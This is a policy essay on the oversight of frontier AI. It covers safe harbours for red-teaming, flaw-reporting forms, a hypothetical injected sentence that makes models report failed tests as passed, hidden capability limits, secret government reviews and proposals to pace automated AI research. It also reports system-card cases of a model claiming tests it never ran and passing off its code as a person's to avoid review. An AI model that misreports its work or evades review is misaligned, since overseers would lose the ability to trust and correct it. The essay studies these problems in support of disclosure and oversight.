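Most AI companies' terms of service forbid people to provoke the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Much of their evidence about how this affected research came from informal discussions among people already doing such work. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

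"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies adopt a safe harbour with two parts. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, including under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing copyright protection. In the technical part, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for the agreed period.

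An attacker could pretend to be a researcher. The legal promise deals with this fairly well, because it protects only people who followed the rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. A company shouldn't have the final say on who acted in good faith, though Anthropic's and Meta's policies at the time allowed this. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious activity is happening. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, people who lost their accounts could appeal to an independent reviewer.

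OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. But a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so the 2024 proposal also asks governments for clear rules.

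*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) supports safe harbours because thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or hires. Outsiders also have more varied backgrounds than a developer's own staff. These benefits depend on letting people the company didn't choose test its models.

A safe harbour still doesn't give researchers the right to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, researchers had to join a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covered vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones". Such an agreement removes the publication deadline and most of the pressure on the company to fix the flaw.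 It may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on or through Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly made it suspend access to the model over such a jailbreak, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to outside pressure.

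### One report for several companies

In 2025 a group that Longpre also led proposed a broader scheme for outsiders to report flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form, the legal and technical protections from the earlier proposal, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. It would work somewhat like CERT/CC, but would also handle non-security problems such as bias and false information.

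FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, is a working version of part of this scheme. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they asked for different information and accepted different kinds of flaws. One had 7 questions and another had 53. Only three let people report anonymously.

Someone using FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could exploit it. The answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. A full report identifies the model and version, describes the behaviour and whom it could harm, and explains how to reproduce it. The reporter can also attach evidence, say how often the flaw occurs and state when they plan to publish. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports about child sexual abuse material, because even possessing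 the evidence may be illegal. It uses a separate question to identify these reports and directs the reporters to the proper authorities.

The reporter can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The reports are machine-readable, so an organisation can import them into its own records. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would be very attractive to attackers.

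There is little evidence so far that the form works. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They revised the form after the researchers pointed out confusing terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option. This shows that people can use the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. At its launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues also say that it doesn't prepare reports for particular regulators.

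A better reporting form can't make a company respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may fear creating a record that someone could use against them in court. They want an independent organisation to judge how serious each report is, tell all affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how long each company takes to fix its model.

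### A flaw in three companies' models

Suppose Company A has released its model, and a university researcher finds that a certain sentence in a project's files makes the model report a failed test as passed. Company B's and Company C's models have the same flaw. In 200 runs of each model, the sentence works 24 times on Company A's, 30 on Company B's and 6 on Company C's.

An attacker could hide the sentence in shared code and get an AI agent running any of the models to approve faulty software. Company A's model can also automate AI research, and the company may be using it to test the model's successor. A dangerous successor could then pass its safety tests.

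The researcher should send all three companies the sentence, the settings and the results, which each company needs to confirm or repair the flaw. All three should receive them on the same day, because if only one company knew, its repair might reveal the flaw to attackers while the other two models were still vulnerable.

The researcher should ask Company A separately whether it has used the model to test the successor, and copy the regulator. Companies B and C don't need the answer to repair their own models, and they could learn from it how far Company A has automated its research. FLARE-AI sends the same report to everyone the reporter selects, so the researcher would need to file two reports.

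The regulator should hear about the flaw on the first day too, even though California's and New York's disclosure laws probably wouldn't require Company A to report it. The regulator needs to know which models have the flaw, what it does and how often. It doesn't need the sentence unless its staff will repeat the tests, and someone could steal or leak any extra copy.

Ninety days is too long to wait for Company A's answer, because the company might finish the successor by then. It should answer within days and repeat any affected safety tests by another method before the successor does more research. The public deadline can stay at 90 days because it serves a different purpose.

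Company C runs 20 tests, sees no failures and closes the report. The researcher's figures show that 20 clean tests were likely even with the flaw present, so the regulator or a coordinator can ask for more. By day 90, Companies A and B have each found no failures in 1,500 runs, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%. Company C has only reduced its rate from 3% to 1%.

| When | The companies | The regulator | The public |
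|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The sentence, settings and results; the question about the successor goes only to Company A | Effects, failure rates, deadline and the question to Company A | Nothing, unless attackers already know the flaw |
| Within a week | Company A identifies and repeats affected safety tests | Company A's answer and new test results | Nothing |
| Day 90 | Any remaining failures | Full results of the repairs | What the flaw does, which models have it, failure rates before and after repair, and how each company responded |
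| Day 180, or earlier if all three have fixed it | Notice of what the researcher will publish | The same notice | The sentence, unless publishing it would still do more harm than good |

The researcher should publish on day 90 even though Company C hasn't finished. Its customers can then stop relying on the model to check tests, and other researchers can look for similar flaws. Leaving out the exact sentence makes an attack harder, though a determined attacker might work out the wording from the description. If Company C wants to keep the sentence secret after day 180, it should have to persuade a coordinator, because the company would benefit from waiting indefinitely. The public should also learn whether Company A repeated its safety tests, but doesn't need results that reveal how the company trains the successor.

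If attackers start using the flaw before day 90, the researcher should warn the public immediately and advise people to check test results themselves. Users can follow that advice without knowing the sentence.

### Announcing a weakness without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

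There is a good case for withholding the method. Organisations can solve the problem by switching to the newer standards, without knowing how the attack works. Switching takes a long time, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline starting with the announcement would end in early March, possibly before even they were ready. Attackers learn from the announcement that there is something to find, but everyone else gets a reason to hurry.

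Outsiders cannot check a claim about a flaw when its details are withheld. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had said which current standards were affected, or whether the findings broke them or merely weakened the assumptions behind them. Without this information, people spread rumours that widely used encryption had failed and that banks might be vulnerable within days. An organisation with hundreds of systems to move to new encryption also can't tell which to move first.

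Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication was much less risky. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

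The December claim has some outside support. That month, The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The confirmation is useful evidence for anyone who trusts the agency, but it doesn't let independent cryptographers look for mistakes or judge how urgent the problem is. The companies could let a few of them study the method in confidence and publish their conclusions. The companies could also set a date for publishing the method, which their statement doesn't do.

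A company that announced a secret method of self-improvement would be asking for even more trust, because investors might reward it for a breakthrough that nobody could check.

### Flaws outsiders cannot reach

Researchers can report flaws only in systems they can use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues limited their 2024 proposal to publicly released systems. FLARE-AI accepts reports about any system, but outsiders have nothing to report about a model that only its developer's employees can use. In the example above, the university researcher could find the flaw only because Company A had released its model. Before then, neither a safe harbour nor a reporting form would have helped the researcher find it.

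The company's own staff may find such a flaw and not report it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies are often the first to detect harm from their products and can easily hide the evidence, because their researchers sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. The paper cites four Meta employees who claimed that the company had hidden research on risks to children and gave Congress documents to support the claim. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

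Reports of flaws in released models can still help find flaws in internal ones. Company A's successor model probably learned from much of the same data as its public model, so it may have the same flaws. A regulator could require a company that receives a serious report to test its internal models for the reported flaw and disclose the results confidentially. That would catch shared flaws, but a flaw that first appears in the successor would still be visible only to Company A's staff and any investigators it lets in.

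## Limits on released models set by companies and the US government

A company that sells access to a model can limit what customers do with it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tried to stop customers from using the model to build rival frontier models. Three days later, a US government order led it to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. Both limits mainly affected people outside the company.

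### A hidden limit on AI research

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. They share weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

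Anthropic at first handled requests about frontier model development differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well, and the limit would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, Anthropic's report on tests and safeguards published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could weaken the answers by rewriting the user's request, altering the model's activations or making small changes to its weights. The limit covered work such as building the software for a large training run or designing AI chips.

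Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of an individual organisation's requests. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers or more. If they used Claude ten times as much, the figure would be about 3%.

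Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, explains that the company feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic reasoned that classifiers would also hold back the developers most willing to break the terms.

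The company gave its reason for hiding the limit only after the protests began. Users can test a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests. This matters when the targeted requests are rare. If 300 requests in a million concern frontier development, a broad classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others will flag about 1,000 harmless requests, more than three for every targeted one.

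The protests started within hours of the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 11 June Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about biology did. Software developers who connect to the model directly would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

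### The complaint about secrecy and the complaint about the limit

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users can try another tool after a refusal, but they may build on a deliberately weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened.

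The secrecy would also have damaged outside scrutiny. If a university group had tested how well Fable 5 could speed up the training of a large model, the hidden limit would have lowered Fable 5's score, and the group might have told the public that automated AI research was further off than it was. With a visible limit, such a group at least knows which results to discard.

The hidden limit could also have made a dangerous flaw harder to recognise. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model might cause harm. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic would have deliberately made Fable 5 do a mild version of this. A researcher who noticed bad work on a training system couldn't have told whether the company or the model was responsible.

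Anthropic had a fair point that people can probe a visible safeguard, but it could have told users whenever a limit applied while keeping secret how the classifiers work. It now does something close to this, which almost completely resolves the complaint about secrecy.

The notices don't address the objection that the limit shouldn't exist. Willison welcomed them but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that keeping such abilities in a few hands slows science and harms humanity, and gave AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease as examples. Anthropic says the limit shouldn't affect most AI research, though a broad classifier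 could flag some medical projects by mistake.

A company doesn't need a safety reason to refuse to help its competitors, but if safety is the reason, this limit is poorly targeted. Anthropic's strongest rivals can use their own capable models instead. The limit matters most to smaller developers and universities, which are further from recursive self-improvement and include many of the people who might look for flaws. Even they lose little, since they can still use Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best widely available model until that week. The limit also doesn't cover ordinary coding, which is a large part of how AI speeds up research.

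Limiting released models might still delay a less careful developer a little by denying it the best help with its hardest engineering problems. Nobody has published evidence of how long the delay would be, and a determined developer could split a project into pieces that each look harmless.

### Howard's opposite proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, proposed nearly the reverse of Anthropic's policy. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that no company could use its lead to gain a dangerous amount of power. He meant the proposal for companies that say they want a slowdown. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself and would rather open it up to as many people as possible.

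The frontier could still advance. Suppose Company A's model scores 100 on some measure of ability, and Company B's scores 90. Company B uses Company A's model in its research and builds one that scores 105. Company B must then stop using its new model for frontier work because it is the top model, but Company A may use it, and builds one that scores 110. The process stops only if no one can use the best model to overtake its owner. The leader could also keep improving its model with older tools and human researchers.

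Taking turns like this would probably be slower than letting one company run the whole loop, because each model would have to go on general release, where outsiders could examine it, before it could help build a better one. The rule would also shrink the leader's advantage. That is good for the balance of power but may be bad for safety, since a narrow lead makes disaster more likely in the 2013 race model.

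The term "top-ranked" is another weak point, because public rankings cover models that outsiders can test. A company could keep a better model off the rankings, use it for research and truthfully say that it wasn't using the top-ranked one. Enforcing the rule would therefore require inspectors with access to the company's internal systems. They would also have to decide what counts as frontier work, since the same model might write experiments on safety and on training methods on the same day.

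Still, Howard identified the main weakness in Anthropic's policy. In the company's video for investors, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown said Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days with almost no human help. Such work used to take dozens of engineers months. This work is similar to the engineering for which Anthropic gives its customers a weaker model.

The useful half of the proposal is its restriction on the leading company. That company could hold off on using its best model to develop a successor until outsiders had accepted its safety case, without also helping its rivals do the same research. Anthropic's objection to pausing unilaterally would still apply, but less strongly to a company with a long lead.

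### What the US government did in the summer of 2026

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the testing process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

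The order cites the president's general powers under the Constitution and the law but names no statute that authorises the reviews. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power, an export-control directive telling Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

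Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply within the United States, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that worked by asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the examples it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear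 and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Outsiders can't judge which was right because the government didn't publish its evidence.

Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for organisations that the government had approved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed an export licence for either model.

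On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

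| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary early access | The president's general powers; no particular statute named |
| 12 June | Order to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Export-control powers |
| 26 June | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | A request to OpenAI |
| 30 June | End of the licence requirement for Anthropic's models | Export-control powers |
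| 8 July | Approval for a broad release of GPT-5.6 | None disclosed |

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name, though it also thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about licensing on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

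David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting American models could end the country's lead. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as capable as the best American ones at cybersecurity. If so, delaying an American release does less to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, who can use a Chinese model instead. A delay can still give defenders time to use the new model to find flaws before everyone else gets it.

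### The framework that the White House kept private

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August a White House official announced that it was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials told a group of technology companies at a briefing that the government would not publish the text, according to Semafor.

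Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Nobody at the briefing got a clear definition of "state-of-the-art". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that "national-security risk" had no clear definition either. Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready for launch rather than early versions.

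Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents, including the text of the framework and its legal basis.

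On 30 October the US government withheld all 30 records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index of these records, which total 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records name the trusted partners that could use a model before its release. As the legal basis, the government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

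The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and it relied partly on an exemption for properly classified information. Yet in August an official had told reporters who asked about the framework, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have classified the document later, or the government may be stretching the exemption. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling in the documents it reviewed in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that month that the administration would not produce the text. Later reports do not mention a release.

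### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that companies might game known benchmarks to escape regulation. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the test questions which attacks the National Security Agency fears most. Criminals could use full results to choose a model and decide what to ask it. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House cited national security in telling the federal centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its evaluations.

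Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. The government says it drew the names from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing them could also help thieves, who might find it easier to steal an unreleased model from a partner than from the developer. But the public can't check for favouritism without knowing who got early access. The Center for American Progress, for example, imagines the government giving a new model to one political party's national committee before an election and not to the other's.

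The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules themselves. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for granting access, but not for the classified tests or the score at which a model becomes covered. Without the requested information, it argues, Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review it and excluded companies can't find out why they were left out. Researchers who want to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in also don't know whether the government's reviews cover that kind of failure.

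In September, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen and Free Press, along with the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The coalition warned that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the largest companies. Adam Thierer of R Street had already called the system arbitrary and burdensome. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

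Secrecy could weaken the reviews. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

A driving test shows how the government could separate the two. Everyone can read the rules of the road and find out which skills the examiner will assess, but candidates don't get the exact route in advance. Applying this to AI reviews gives roughly the following division:

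| Information | Risk of publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and methods | Companies could train for the test, and attackers could learn from it | Outside experts can't check whether the test is any good |
| Exact score that makes a model covered | A company could keep a model just below it | Companies can't predict the decision |
| Plain description of the abilities that matter | Small | Nobody can tell whether the reviews cover the right dangers |
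| Who decides, how long it takes and how to appeal | Almost none | Officials could treat companies differently without anyone noticing |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Small | Excluded organisations can't challenge the choice |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves could target them | The public can't check for favouritism |

The exact threshold score should be secret, like the tests, because a developer would mainly use it to stay just under it. The government could still describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its own cybersecurity threshold. A few outside experts with security clearances could check the secret tests and report publicly on whether the tests matched the published criteria.

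### Self-improvement inside the company

Neither kind of limit does much to stop a company from using its model to build a successor. Anthropic's limit applies to customers who use Fable 5. Anthropic's own staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before either form went on sale, and they could continue under both the hidden limit and its visible replacement. Anthropic's June figures, reported by Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, show that AI was writing 80% of the company's code and that its engineers were producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier.

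The company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. But the system card lists shortcomings that would matter a great deal in a model building its successor. In one case the model reported testing its work end to end when it had not. In another it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Outside developers who ask for help with a training system now get an older model, while the company, which found these problems, can keep using Mythos 5 for the same purpose.

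The government's reviews begin too late. Company A released its model in September, so a 30-day review would take place in August, four months after the model began work on a successor. If the company never planned to share the model with anyone, the order would set no deadline for offering the government access.

One reported part of the framework does restrict companies' internal use of a model. Nolan writes that during a review, developers would keep the model in a secure environment, log access to it in detail and limit their employees' use of it. This could interrupt research with the model for up to a month. But these restrictions would apply only to companies that volunteered, and staff could switch to another internal model, perhaps the model's successor. Since the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't tell how strict the limit on employee use is or whether it has exceptions.

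The reviews may also test for the wrong ability. The executive order bases coverage on advanced cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but only average at hacking. Someone who wanted a bar on early self-improvement would worry more about that model than about one that was mainly good at hacking. The reported definition refers to national security risks more broadly and might include it, but the companies at the briefing apparently weren't sure what the definition meant.

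The export-control order restricted a company's internal work more than the other limits did. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it barred some researchers from using the company's best models. But it restricted people by nationality, regardless of what they were working on. As Anthropic described it, the order didn't forbid American staff to use Mythos 5 to develop a successor, and it lasted only 18 days. It shows that the government can restrict internal use quickly, although a court might not accept export law as a basis for restricting AI research by Americans.

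Like other rules tied to release, these measures give companies a reason to keep their best models private, and the sudden recall of Fable 5 strengthens that reason. To limit self-improvement, a review would have to test a model's ability to do AI research, and start before the company first gave it a substantial amount of that work. The June order already lets developers consult the government about models "under development", so a company could volunteer for an earlier review, but the order doesn't require one.

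## Slowing automated AI research by international agreement

If the US government made one company wait for a review before using its model to build a successor, the company's rivals, some of them abroad, could carry on. Many people who want to slow or "pace" automated AI research therefore want an agreement that covers every leading developer.

### What one company's halt would achieve

Suppose Company A would finish its next model in six months and Company B would finish a similar one in fourteen. If Company A stops, the world gets such a model eight months later, from Company B. The delay helps only if someone uses it to make Company B's model safer. Meanwhile, Company A loses sales and probably some of its best researchers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all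 developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

A country that halts alone, like a company that does so, gives its rivals time to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that an American halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China that other countries ignored might gain a couple of years. By July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model roughly matched the best closed models on sale, so the six-month estimate may now be too high.

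A halt by the leading country does more to slow AI research if other countries depend on that country's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is a reason for the United States to slow its own companies first, though nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

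A short halt is less disruptive, and Anthropic has begun one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that in late November 2026 the company adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

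If a new generation took four weeks to build, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations from 13 a year to about 9, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to three or four. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

### Anthropic's conditions for a longer pause

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause temporarily if the means of verification existed and the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

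Agreeing on the same terms would be difficult. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, while OpenAI promises to halt only at five times the 2024 pace, so a common trigger would have to replace both. Companies could still disagree in good faith about whether they had reached it, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows. Deciding when a pause should end would be just as hard. A pause with a fixed end date could expire before anyone had made AI safer, while one that required solving alignment first might last indefinitely.

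Anthropic also distinguishes between detecting a violation and verifying that there is none. Detection is the lower standard, but even that is harder for AI than for most weapons, because AI equipment has many ordinary uses and whoever cheats could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems before, such as the one under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the verification equipment and the trust took decades to build.

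Critics doubted both the plan and Anthropic's motive. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the technology analyst Rob Enderle, who thinks scattered computers and research are far harder to track than nuclear facilities, and that Anthropic's post was mostly marketing. A company can use strict conditions to support a pause it never expects to make. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that people also called for a pause in 2023, and that neither human extinction nor mass unemployment followed. But the models of 2023 did little AI research, so the years since are weak evidence about models that do much of it.

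By September, Amodei had gone from wanting the option to slow down to arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow their models' improvement now so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei added that progress would still seem fast.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

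A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

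OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The number of senior scientists who signed is more striking than these percentages, which include employees who do no research and so are weak evidence of what most researchers think.

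The signatories disagree about what they want. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

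Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for understating the danger. He thought it should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, and doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once self-improvement was under way. Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but thinks far fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop". The letter's vague wording made it easier to sign, but a government could also support it without accepting any particular limit.

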